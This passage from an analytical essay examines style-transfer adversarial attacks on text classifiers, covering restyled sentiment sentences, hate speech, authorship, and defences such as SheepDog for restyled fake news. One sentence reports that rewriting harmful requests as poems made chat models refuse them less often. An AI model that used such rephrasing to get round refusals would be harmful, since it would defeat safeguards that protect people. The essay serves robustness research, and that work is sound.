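| Shakespeare | 89.11% | 83.14% | 80.05% | 64.56% |
| Bible | 84.52% | 83.14% | 70.99% | 63.07% |
| Poetry | 86.01% | 85.78% | 68.58% | 69.27% |

GPT-4 was at least 83% accurate on every set of rewrites, while GPT-3.5's accuracy fell as low as 63.07%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are more vulnerable to less common styles. They chose tweets as the familiar style because tweets are common on the web, and both models did better on tweets than on the three literary styles.

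This conclusion is uncertain because rewriting a sentence in a rare style is also more likely to lose its original label. Raters in You et al. found twice as many lost labels among biblical rewrites as among tweets. We would expect accuracy to drop from tweets to biblical rewrites if the models had trouble with archaic English, but also if they classified every sentence correctly as rewritten and more of the biblical rewrites had lost their original label.

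Replacing individual words gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't involve a paraphraser. It lowered GPT-4's score by only 1.7 points, whereas the full Shakespearean rewrites lowered it by 5.3 points at p = 0 and 11.2 at p = 0.6. Archaic vocabulary therefore seems to have been a minor problem for GPT-4, although the comparison is imperfect because replacing a few words also produces a weaker style than rewriting the whole sentence.

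In a published example, the original review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". With Shakespearean words, this becomes "a refreshingly serious behold at young distaff", which is absurd but still favourable. One of the full rewrites, at p = 0.6, changes it to "a soberly sad look on young women". A negative label for this version is arguably correct, but the test would count it as an error.

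GPT-3.5's errors are harder to blame on the rewriting. On the same 872 Shakespearean sentences at p = 0.6, GPT-3.5 made about 309 errors and GPT-4 made about 147. GPT-4 must therefore have given the original label to at least 162 of the sentences that GPT-3.5 got wrong. GPT-4 may have guessed some of those labels correctly by luck, but most of the sentences probably still contained enough information for a competent reader to identify the label.

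### Showing the model some examples

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the causes. They put eight labelled reviews in the prompt before asking for a judgement. These were either ordinary SST-2 reviews or the same reviews after STRAP had rewritten them in the style of the test sentences, at p = 0.6.

| Test sentences (p = 0.6) | GPT-3.5, ordinary examples | GPT-3.5, examples in target style | GPT-4, ordinary examples | GPT-4, examples in target style |
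|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 83.45% | 83.45% | 93.00% | 93.16% |
| Shakespeare | 67.70% | 74.20% | 86.77% | 87.73% |
| Bible | 64.95% | 71.29% | 83.22% | 84.63% |
| Poetry | 72.28% | 78.94% | 87.96% | 89.18% |

On Shakespeare, the restyled examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.20%, compared with 67.70% with ordinary ones. Both conditions used the same test sentences and recorded labels, including any rewrites that had lost their sentiment, so the gain must come from how the model handled the sentences. Learning the task or the expected form of the answer can't explain the gain, because the ordinary examples taught those too.

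At least some of GPT-3.5's errors were therefore due to unfamiliar text or a misleading cue. With ordinary examples, it scored 90.67% on the original reviews, 23 points more than on the Shakespearean ones. The restyled examples closed a little over a quarter of that gap. This probably understates how much an unfamiliar style matters, because eight sentences give the model little exposure to Elizabethan English. Restyled examples brought no gain on tweets, where the style was already familiar. GPT-3.5's results varied by two or three points between runs, but similar gains in all three literary styles are unlikely to be due to chance.

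It's less clear what the model learned from the examples. It may have become more familiar with the language, or learned that both good and bad reviews can sound like Shakespeare, which would make the style a weaker cue to sentiment. Knowing whether GPT-3.5's errors had leaned towards one class would help to decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. The examples also came from STRAP, so GPT-3.5 could have learned to handle STRAP's odd phrasing rather than Shakespeare's style. Testing a third set of examples, paraphrased but not restyled, would have shown how much of the gain depended on style.

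GPT-4 gained only 1.0 to 1.4 points in the literary styles. Either eight examples were too few to help much, or most of its remaining errors were on sentences that no example could have helped it classify correctly.

### Newer models on the same sentences

Two years later, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of newer models on the same rewritten sentences. Scores for some of these models appear here beside GPT-4's from 2023.

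| Style | p | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0 | 90.37% | 90.37% | 92.09% | 92.32% | 93.34% |
| | 0.6 | 90.60% | 89.56% | 90.83% | 90.83% | 92.04% |
| Shakespeare | 0 | 89.11% | 88.30% | 90.25% | 90.02% | 89.43% |
| | 0.6 | 83.14% | 82.34% | 84.52% | 85.21% | 84.86% |
| Bible | 0 | 84.52% | 84.29% | 86.47% | 85.44% | 85.90% |
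| | 0.6 | 83.14% | 81.31% | 83.60% | 83.49% | 80.55% |
| Poetry | 0 | 86.01% | 84.52% | 86.24% | 86.35% | 85.25% |
| | 0.6 | 85.78% | 85.78% | 87.39% | 86.93% | 84.73% |

The models score similarly. On biblical sentences at p = 0.6, the best model Deniz and colleagues list scores 83.79%, and GPT-4 scores 83.14%. With 872 sentences, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, does about as well as the large commercial ones on most of the rewrites.

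A common limit across models makes more sense if it comes from the rewritten sentences themselves. If unfamiliar language were still causing most of the errors, we would expect better models to make fewer of them, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. But when a rewrite has lost its sentiment, even a better model can only guess, and when the sentiment has reversed, a better model is more likely to detect the new sentiment, which the test counts as wrong.

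People seem to reach a similar limit in accuracy. In You and colleagues' study, human raters judged that 78 of the 100 biblical STRAP sentences kept their label, and 17 were unclear or tied. If forced to choose between positive and negative, the raters would have guessed about half of those 17 correctly, bringing the total to 86 or 87. The four newer models in the table score between 81% and 86% on biblical sentences. The raters saw a different and much smaller sample, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

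For these models, lost labels could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in accuracy from one rewrite. Confirming this would require people to label the same 872 sentences in each style.

Some other models did much worse, but not necessarily because of style. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.07%, while random guessing would give about 50%. It scored only 24.18% on reviews with nothing worse than misspellings and extra spaces. It probably gave many answers that the scoring program couldn't use. Deniz and colleagues also overstate the overall scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, describing them as above 90% when their own results give 88.62% and 86.95%.

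### What archaic text looks like inside a model

Accuracy can't show directly whether a text is unfamiliar to a model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of unfamiliarity in a model's internal activity. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, so they knew its training data contained no Shakespeare.

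A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild x from a few active features out of several thousand. It computes the strength of each feature, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then computes the reconstruction, Dz. If a text resembles the training data, a few common features should be enough to reconstruct it well. An unusual text should need more features or rarer ones, and its reconstruction may still be poor.

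Suresh and colleagues combine these signs in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, its typical size on the training data. In the second term, pᵢ is the fraction of the time feature i was active during training. A feature active half the time adds nothing, because log 1 = 0, while one active 1% of the time has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6.

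The mean score was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for a collection of fairly modern poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The poems' scores overlapped more with the stories' scores than Shakespeare's did. Archaic writing therefore produces a measurable difference inside a model that wasn't trained on it.

The experiment doesn't show how unfamiliar such text is to the classifiers in the other studies. Most language models were trained on some Shakespeare, and STRAP's imitations differ from the original plays and poems. When Suresh and colleagues applied the score to the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, they tested typing errors instead of literary styles. Putting an error in 80% of words raised the mean score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores for clean and damaged text overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data included many typing errors.

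Typing errors can also reduce accuracy without changing the correct answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, errors in 5% of the words in the questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the errors. The typing errors cannot have changed many of the correct answers, so the unfamiliar spelling must have caused real mistakes.

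Misspellings and extra spaces lowered GPT-4's score on film reviews by only 0.6 points. Sentiment may be easier to judge from damaged text because one clear word such as "dreadful" is often enough, while misreading a single word can lead to a wrong answer on a factual question. The effect of unfamiliar language on a classifier in one task is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in another.

Suresh and colleagues didn't test whether classifiers make more errors on archaic text with higher energy scores. Someone could check this by scoring both STRAP's restyled sentences and its plain paraphrases, keeping only sentences that people still give the original label. If errors rose with the score equally in both groups, unfamiliar language would be a sufficient explanation. If the restyled sentences still caused more errors at the same score, that would be evidence of a cue.

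## Whether style is independent of the label

A classifier that uses style as a cue makes an error only when style has no bearing on the true label. Qi and colleagues assume that style is "naturally irrelevant" to most natural language processing tasks. But "irrelevant" could mean three things, and a task can meet one definition without meeting the others.

### Three senses of "irrelevant"

Suppose that a text x expresses content c in style s, so that x = r(c, s). Let y be its true label, and let h(x) be the label that people would give it if they saw only the text. The irrelevance of style could then mean any of these:

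1. Content alone fixes the label: y = g(c) for some function g.
2. Style and label are uncorrelated in real text: P(y | s) = P(y) for every label and every style.
3. Changing the style while keeping the content would not change people's answers: h(r(c, s)) = h(r(c, s′)) for any two styles s and s′.

The case for style attacks assumes that a text's content determines its label, whatever its style. When human judgement defines the true label, as in SST-2, this means that restyling a text wouldn't change the label people give it. When the label records a fact, such as the section in which a news article ran, readers can guess wrongly, so their answers could change with the style even if the true label doesn't.

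Whether style and label are correlated depends on how people write. If film reviews are labelled only by whether the reviewer recommends the film, but reviewers tend to use slang when they are annoyed, slang will probably be more common in the negative reviews.

| | Slangy | Formal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Negative | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Each review's label here depends only on its content, so rewriting a slangy review in formal English wouldn't change whether it recommends the film. But style is still correlated with the label, since 80% of the slangy reviews are negative, compared with 50% of all reviews. A classifier that used only style would label 800 of the 1,000 reviews correctly.

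A classifier trained on these reviews would therefore benefit from using style. Suppose a slangy review's other wording is three times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, while slang is four times as likely in a negative review. If the two clues are independent within each class, the odds that the review is positive are 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, a probability of 43%, and the classifier should label it "negative". If the same review is rewritten in formal English, which is four times as likely in a positive review, the odds become 3 × 4 = 12, a probability of 92%, and the classifier should label it "positive".

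The reviewer's verdict is the same in both versions of the review, so one of the classifier's two answers must be wrong. But the classifier's rule makes fewer mistakes on natural reviews than a rule that ignores style. Qi and colleagues would be right to call this flip an error, but it would be odd to blame the error on a poor grasp of style. The classifier has learned a real correlation between style and verdict, and the attack breaks that correlation by restyling reviews regardless of their verdict.

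Changing a text's style can also change its label even when style and label are uncorrelated. Suppose that 1,000 reviews divide equally into sincere praise, ironic praise, sincere insults and affectionate mock insults. Half of the sincere reviews and half of the ironic ones are negative, so style and label are uncorrelated. But changing a review from ironic to sincere while keeping its literal claim reverses its label every time. We therefore can't determine whether restyling preserves labels by measuring correlations in real text.

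### Can style be separated from content?

Qi and colleagues define style as "independent from semantics", citing a 1987 article by Eduard Hovy and a 1993 article by Chrysanne DiMarco and Graeme Hirst. A year earlier, Krishna and colleagues had cited the same two articles, among others, for an almost identical definition, but they wrote that style is "distinct from" content. This is a weaker claim, because two things can be distinct but not independent, like people's height and weight.

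Neither of the cited works supports the stronger wording. *Generating natural language under pragmatic constraints* (Hovy, 1987) is about the goals that lead people to produce a text and how those goals shape its grammar. It is part of Hovy's work on PAULINE, a program that could tell one story in over 100 ways depending on the speaker, the listener and the setting. In a companion paper, *What Makes Language Formal?* (Hovy, 1987), Hovy writes that speakers convey information beyond the literal meaning of their words, and that this information often affects the listener more than the literal meaning does. The level of formality is one of the strongest means of conveying it.

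PAULINE's rules for formality tie style closely to the speaker's aims. The program uses colloquial English with friends, normal English with acquaintances and "highfalutin" English with strangers. It then moves one step towards colloquial if the speaker wants to seem close to the listener, or one step away to seem distant. Finally, it inverts the setting if the speaker wants to make the listener angry, so a speaker who wanted to annoy a friend would switch to stiff, formal English. In text written by these rules, formality would be correlated with hostility even if the facts in the story stayed the same.

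Hovy's work gives some support to separating style from opinion. His program PAULINE had one set of goals for opinion and another for style, as Hoeppner (1990) explains in a review of Hovy's book on it. The program's formal and colloquial accounts of a student protest at Yale differ mostly in wording. Several politicians and academics "expressed criticism of" the university's action in one account and "criticized" it in the other. Few readers would think the two accounts took different sides.

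Hovy made PAULINE's text favor one side by changing its content. Another paper on the program, Hovy's *Interpretation in Generation* (1987), includes a version hostile to the protesters, in which they "took over" a plaza "in order to force" the university to sell its investments. Hovy points out that the original story contained none of these interpretations, so a reader who judged this version differently would be responding to new content.

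But PAULINE, Hovy's program, also expressed opinions through small wording choices. Hoeppner's examples include "wimpy" instead of "small", adverbs such as "really" and "slightly", and the order of clauses. These are patterns of word choice and sentence structure, so they count as style under Qi and colleagues' definition, even though PAULINE chose them to express an opinion.

The other cited work, *A Computational Theory of Goal-Directed Style in Syntax* (DiMarco and Hirst, 1993), directly contradicts the claim of independence by calling style "an essential part of meaning". DiMarco and Hirst compare five translations of a Bible verse about a house that collapses in a storm. One ends with "great was the fall of it", while another says the house "was completely ruined". They think all five have the same essential content but some are far more dramatic. In their view, word choice and sentence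 structure also convey opinions, emotions and personal relationships, and nobody can utter a sentence so that only its propositional content counts.

Propositional content is the bare claim that a sentence makes about the world. DiMarco and Hirst are therefore willing to separate style from content in this narrow sense, but not from meaning as a whole. This creates a problem for the argument behind style attacks, which needs "content" to mean the same thing in each premise:

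- If content is only the bare claim, style can change while content stays the same, as it does between Bible translations. But content may then fail to fix a sentiment label, because some of the writer's opinion lies in the style.
- If content includes the writer's attitude, it can fix the sentiment label. But many changes of style will then change the content too, and a rewriting system has to preserve much more than the facts.

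The argument seems convincing if we take "content" to mean bare claims in the premise that style can vary freely, and attitudes in the premise that content determines the label.

The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert rejects the separation altogether. *Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019) summarises her 2008 account, in which features of language point to a social group and, through it, to the traits people associate with that group. Someone who writes "nothin'" instead of "nothing" might come across as relaxed or as uneducated. In her later work, a change of style creates a new persona. If this is right, every change of style changes what a text conveys.

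Style attacks could still be valid despite this objection, because they only need to preserve the part of meaning that determines the label. Rewriting a negative film review so that its author sounds less educated changes the review's social meaning, but it can leave the sentiment the same. The relevant part of meaning depends on the task, and Eckert's view is a stronger objection when the label depends on who is speaking, as it sometimes does in hate speech.

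Krishna and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating style as variation among sentences with approximately the same meaning. This is sensible for building a rewriting system, but "approximately" may be too loose to guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose readers give each review x a score t(x) from −12 (very negative) to +12 (very positive), and two sentences can differ by up to δ points and still count as paraphrases. Restyling is then certain to keep the label only if |t(x)| > δ.

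With δ = 4, a review at −3 can rise to +1 and become positive, while an equally good paraphrase of a review at −10 can rise only to −6 and stays negative. SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, which removes the reviews closest to the boundary but not all the mild ones.

### How style and labels vary together

Qi and colleagues cite a 1987 article by Eduard Hovy for the independence of style. Hovy is also the second author of *Style is NOT a single variable*, which counts sentiment and offensiveness as styles, alongside formality, politeness, sarcasm and others. Kang and Hovy argue that an author's styles vary together. If sentiment is a style, style can't be irrelevant to sentiment classification, but this is partly a matter of terminology. Evidence on whether the other styles go with particular labels is more useful.

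Kang and Hovy brought together datasets for 15 styles, including sentiment data from the same collection of film reviews as SST-2. In text written by people, they found statistically significant links between some styles, such as impoliteness and offensiveness. They also found that some styles, such as impoliteness and positive sentiment, clashed when they had a program generate text that combined them.

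Because of these links, style and label are probably correlated in sentiment and hate-speech data. For a classifier trained on natural text, rudeness would be useful evidence that a review is negative. But impoliteness and offensiveness may be linked partly because the two categories overlap. An insult can be both, so the link doesn't show that a separate feature of style predicts the label.

Kang and Hovy also compared language models trained on one style at a time with a model trained on all the styles. They tested the models on texts that people had labelled for all 15 styles and scored the results with F1 (out of 100), which balances missed cases against false alarms.

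| Label to predict | T5 model trained on one style | T5-based model trained on all styles |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 36.9 | 45.9 |
| Sentiment | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Politeness | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Formality | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Sarcasm | 37.7 | 37.4 |

Recognition of offensiveness and sentiment improved most with training on all styles. Learning about other styles may help a model recognise these two, or training on many datasets may have helped it handle more varied text. On the sentiment dataset's own test reviews, the training made almost no difference (97.0 before, 96.6 after), which fits the second explanation better. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of a correlation between style and sentiment.

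A more direct test is to remove the style from texts and measure how much information about the label is left. Li and colleagues came close to this with students' forum posts. They had a language model reduce each post to a bullet-point summary, which was meant to keep the content and discard the style, and then write a new post from the summary. In other versions, the model also received a template of the original post's structure, or the template and examples of posts in a similar style.

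They then trained small classifiers on the rewritten posts and tested them on original ones. One task was to predict how confused a student was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other was to predict which of ten subjects, such as biology or philosophy, a question was about. The table shows how their scores differed from those of classifiers trained on the original posts. The first column is in points of R², the share of the variation in confusion that a model explains, and the second is in points of F1.

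| Training posts rewritten from | Confusion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | −10.1 | −1.9 |
| Summary and template | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Summary, template and examples of the style | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Whole post, paraphrased directly | −1.1 | +0.1 |

The subject label could still be recovered after almost any rewriting, but the confusion label was much harder to recover from a summary. Li and colleagues explain that students express confusion largely through emotion and register, whereas subject depends mainly on content.

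The large loss probably isn't due to register alone. A summary might leave out a phrase such as "I'm totally lost", which is arguably content. The direct paraphrases lost only 1.1 points, even though the example Li and colleagues print turned a student's casual post into more formal English. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the smaller differences in the confusion column could be chance. But the two tasks differ clearly enough to cast doubt on a general claim about "most NLP tasks".

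### News topic

Of the three tasks that Qi and colleagues attacked, news topic classification has the label that depends least on style. Rewording an AG's News article can't change its recorded category. Content doesn't completely determine the category, since an article about the sale of a football club could appear under business or sports. But it's hard to think of a case where rewriting the article in biblical English would move it from one section to the other.

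Style and topic may still be correlated. Match reports and market reports each have their own stock phrases and sentence structures, and a classifier could learn to rely on them. Restyling would then flip its predictions, and these flips would be real errors.

Every flip on AG's News counts as an error against the recorded category, but it is a classifier mistake only if a reader could still recognise the topic. StyleAdv's flips on news may be better evidence of classifier mistakes than its more numerous flips on film reviews, but nobody checked whether the topics remained recognisable.

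As with news topic, style is independent of the label for harmful requests to chat models, because whether a model should refuse depends on what the request asks for. Putting a harmful request into verse therefore should not make a model less likely to refuse it, but *AI language models duped by poems* (DW, 2025) reported that models refused less often when researchers did this.

### Sentiment

Sentiment is less independent of style because writers express the strength of an opinion partly through style. "The film is slightly slow" and "the film is really slow" make the same complaint with different force. A rewriting system that adds or removes such words will rarely turn strong criticism into praise, but it can push mild criticism over the boundary, as with the review at −3.

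Style transfer can reverse the sentiment of an ironic sentence. Most readers would take "Oh great, another sequel" as a complaint, but a formal version might be "It is excellent that there is a further sequel", which reads as praise. The literal claim is the same, but the cues to irony are gone. We could say that the change of style altered the label, so the literal claim doesn't determine sentiment, or that the real content was the complaint, which the rewriting system failed to preserve. Either way, a classifier that outputs negative for the first sentence and positive for the second labels both correctly.

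Sarcasm is also hard for people to identify. When Kang and Hovy had five people label each of 500 texts, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.81 for sentiment, the highest of any style, but only 0.38 for sarcasm. This suggests that people usually agree on a sentence's sentiment but often disagree about whether it is sarcastic. If a sentence's sentiment depends on whether it is sarcastic, it may have no true label for an attack to preserve.

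When a style rewrite changes a classifier's prediction on SST-2, the new prediction is an error if the original opinion is still clear, correct if the opinion has reversed, and undecidable if the rewrite is neutral or ambiguous. People judged only 49.5% of the StyleAdv successes they checked to be valid, so about half were correct predictions or undecidable.

Content seems to determine the label for blunt opinions, which may be the majority of film reviews. "This is an infuriating film" would be negative in any style that kept the word "infuriating" or something close to it. But a search for flips tends to select mild and ironic reviews, because they are easier to push across the boundary.

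### Hate speech

StyleAdv's flip rates were lowest on hate speech, but its flips there are the hardest to interpret. Researchers disagree on whether changing a sentence from hateful to harmless is a change of style. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as "essentially a TST [text style transfer] task", so in their view style transfer can change this label on purpose. Krishna and colleagues would presumably call this change attribute transfer, as they do for sentiment.

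An example in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey shows why style is hard to separate from content. "He's an old geezer who doesn't understand technology" becomes "He's an older individual who may not be familiar with the technology." Replacing "old geezer" could pass for a change of register, but replacing "doesn't understand" with "may not be familiar with" weakens the claim. Both changes make the sentence less insulting.

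In HS, a sentence is hateful because it attacks a group. Sometimes the claim itself is the attack. A call to expel an ethnic group from a country is hateful in slang, formal prose or verse, so a classifier that changes its label after restyling has made an error. In other sentences, the attack is a single word. Restyling could replace the slur in "My neighbours are [slur]" with the group's ordinary name. The new sentence identifies the same people but doesn't attack them, so a classifier that labels the original hateful and the new version clean is correct both times.

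Crude language is a poor guide to whether a tweet is hate speech. One dataset that Kang and Hovy include has about 24,000 tweets, of which 6.8% are labelled as hate speech and 76.3% as merely offensive, so only about 8% of the tweets in these two categories are hateful. A classifier that treated every crude word as hate would wrongly label many tweets as hate speech. Restyling would be a reasonable way to expose this error, because a clean sentence rewritten more crudely, without attacking any group, should keep its "clean" label.

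Dialect raises a different problem, because the recorded labels may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on this data learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its writer identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

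*Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by some of the same researchers, found that ratings also depended on the annotator. Annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

In this case, changing the style while keeping the content does change people's answers, but this suggests that some of the annotators' first answers were mistakes, not that dialect is part of what makes a tweet hateful. Suppose that a dataset wrongly labels a harmless tweet in African American English as offensive, and that a classifier agrees. If someone rewrites the tweet in standard English and the classifier now calls it harmless, the flip would count as a successful attack, even though the new answer is right. The classifier's original answer was wrong, but it counts as correct when the flip rate is calculated because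 it matched the label.

This bias probably has little effect on StyleAdv's results, since the sentences in HS come from a white supremacist forum and none of the attack's five styles is African American English. But it could easily affect the same method applied to tweets.

The label can also depend on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group affectionately among themselves, and dialect may be a reader's only clue that they are doing so. A rewrite that removes the dialect but keeps the slur could make a friendly remark look like an attack. Eckert's objection applies fully here, because the social meaning of style helps determine the label.

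Many flips on hate speech therefore can't be judged from the text alone. The annotators of HS needed earlier posts to judge more than a fifth of the hateful sentences, and Kang and Hovy's annotators agreed much less about offensiveness (an alpha of 0.41) than about sentiment. Anyone rating StyleAdv's hate-speech flips would need to see each post's context and be able to answer "can't tell".

### Authorship

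Style is most clearly tied to the label in authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text. Word choice, punctuation and sentence length are much of the evidence. A classifier that ignored style would have to rely on each author's usual subjects, and it would fail when several authors wrote about the same one.

Yet if the true label is the author of the original text, it stays the same however thoroughly a program restyles that text. A restyled text that the classifier mislabels therefore meets both parts of the definition of an adversarial example.

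Li and colleagues measured how rewriting affects attribution. They gave three programs a rewritten post, along with other posts by every student in the data, and had each program rank the students by how likely they were to be the author. The score was the mean reciprocal rank. If the true author of post i comes out at rank kᵢ, then over n posts:

mean reciprocal rank = (1/n) Σ 1/kᵢ

The researchers divided this score by the score that random ranking would give, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the program identified authors no better than chance. With 1,000 students, random ranking scores about 0.0075. A program that always ranked the true author tenth would score 0.1, or about 13 times chance.

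Rewriting lowered the ratio for all three programs on all three sets of posts. It fell most for the strongest program, which a separate team had trained specifically to recognise authors. On posts from one university, some other rewriting methods hid authorship better but kept less of the original style. This is what we would expect if the programs relied on style.

On the Stack Exchange questions, the same rewriting method lowered the attribution scores but left subject classification almost unchanged. Style therefore mattered for attribution but hardly for subject classification, even though the texts were the same. Whether style is independent of the label depends on the task, so a general definition of style cannot settle it.

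When style transfer makes a classifier name the wrong author, it has removed much of the evidence for the right one, so the error is not good evidence that the classifier was badly trained. Li and colleagues intend the classifier to be wrong, because they want to release students' posts without revealing who wrote them. The question of who wrote a rewritten post may have no single answer, since the student supplied the ideas and a program chose the words.

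## Training classifiers to ignore style

A change of style alone can't fool a classifier whose answers never depend on style. To make classifiers depend less on style, Qi and colleagues suggested adding restyled copies of the training texts or restyling every input before classifying it, and left both for future work. Others have since added restyled copies to the training data, mainly for fake-news detectors, and this helped a good deal. But style can be useful evidence, so classifiers for some tasks shouldn't ignore it.

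### Style invariance

A classifier F is style-invariant if its answer to any content c is the same in every style:

F(r(c, s)) = F(r(c, s′)) for all c, s and s′

Here r(c, s) is content c written in style s. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a more general property in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be a factor that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as an article's tone, and let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier F is counterfactually invariant to Z if F(X(z)) = F(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

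A journalist writes an article only once, so nobody can observe the other version and check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Fake news is probably closer to the second case, since a decision to fabricate a story shapes how it reads. The classifier's output must then be independent of tone within each class:

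F(X) ⊥ Z | Y

A detector that meets this condition catches the same share of fake stories whether they are sober or sensational, and wrongly flags the same share of true stories in either style. Veitch and colleagues train towards it by penalising differences between the outputs for sober and sensational stories with the same label. A classifier can meet the condition without being invariant, because the condition only compares averages, while invariance is defined for individual texts.

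### What a useful cue is worth

Suppose a detector has to classify 1,000 articles, half true and half fake. The content is enough to classify 600 of them correctly but gives no clue about the other 400. Most fakes are sensational and most true stories are sober, so tone matches the class 80% of the time, both for the 600 and for the 400.

A style-invariant detector classifies the 600 articles correctly and guesses on the other 400, getting about half right, for an accuracy of 80%. A detector that uses tone for those 400 gets 320 of them right, for an accuracy of 92%. Ignoring tone lowers accuracy by 12 points on ordinary articles, but it helps if someone changes the tone.

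| Detector | Ordinary articles | Fakes made sober | Fakes made sober, true stories made sensational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tone when content gives no clue | 92% | 76% | 60% |
| Ignores tone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a fraction *a* of each class gets a misleading tone in this way, the first detector's accuracy is (92 − 32*a*)%, which falls below 80% once *a* exceeds 37.5%. Using tone therefore gives better average accuracy until restyling is fairly common, but a platform may care more about the fakes that a determined attacker gets through.

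Even the invariant detector in this example flags 68% of sensational articles and only 32% of sober ones, because more of the sensational ones are fake. Forcing the two rates to match would be a mistake. When Veitch and colleagues applied a penalty for this kind of difference to product reviews where the label caused the text, the classifier became more sensitive to changes it was supposed to ignore.

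In one experiment, they trained BERT to predict whether customers found a review helpful, using data in which positive reviews were usually unhelpful. When they reversed this association in the test data, the ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with the right invariance penalty did better on the reversed data but were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary classifier on data like the training data.

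Invariance is easiest to justify when the association between Z and the label is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious: given Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text provides no more information about the label. They prove that, under some further conditions, the best invariant classifier then has the best worst-case performance across settings where only that association changes.

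The proof doesn't cover cases where Z affects something that matters. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which other customers find more helpful. A classifier invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore the extra detail, even if detail is useful evidence in every setting.

The loss can be much worse for sentiment classification. In the earlier example of sincere and ironic reviews, a style-invariant classifier could use only the literal praise or insult and would be right half the time. If "style" includes sentiment, as it does for Mukherjee and colleagues, an invariant sentiment classifier would have to ignore the sentiment it is meant to predict.

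Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute such as race is equivalent to a standard definition of fairness. A hate-speech classifier that ignores dialect may therefore be preferable even if its test accuracy is lower, especially if the test labels are biased.

### Restyled fake news

Tone helps fake news detectors because reputable outlets tend to write soberly, but a story's truth doesn't depend on its tone. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested detectors on articles with a misleading tone. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. They made one rewrite of each article per outlet and did not search for versions that fooled the detector.

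The articles came from PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN, which contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Wu and colleagues measured F1 averaged over the true and fake classes. With the CNN and National Enquirer rewrites, ten trained detectors lost 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on GossipCop and 13 to 32 on LUN. LLaMA2-13B, a language model they had not trained for the task, had the largest loss, at 38 points.

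Much of the drop in RoBERTa's score on LUN came from restyling the true stories. RoBERTa scored 52.47 when fake stories were rewritten in the style of CNN and true stories in the style of the National Enquirer. Replacing CNN with The New York Times changed the score by about one point, while replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun raised it to 68.31. Someone spreading false news has an obvious reason to make it look like CNN's reporting, but little reason to make other people's true stories look like tabloid gossip. Wu and colleagues don't report scores with only the fake stories restyled, so their figures may overstate the practical threat.

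### Training on several versions of an article

Wu and colleagues' defence, SheepDog, trains a detector to give the same answer to different versions of an article.

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and in a loaded one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering").
2. The detector, built on RoBERTa, predicts whether each of the three versions is true or fake.
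3. A classification loss, L_news, penalises wrong predictions on the original.
4. A style loss, L_style, penalises differences between the prediction for the original and those for the two rewrites. It averages two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when the predicted probabilities match.
5. An attribution loss, L_attr, trains the detector to predict which of four problems GPT-3.5 found in each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources. For true articles, the right answer is always none.

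The detector minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_news + L_style + L_attr. If it gives an original article a 90% chance of being fake but gives the sober version only 40%, the style loss, L_style, pushes the two predictions closer together.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 76.17 | 88.39 | 80.99 |
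| GossipCop | 74.05 | 71.00 | 75.75 | 74.45 |
| LUN | 82.12 | 52.47 | 93.04 | 85.63 |

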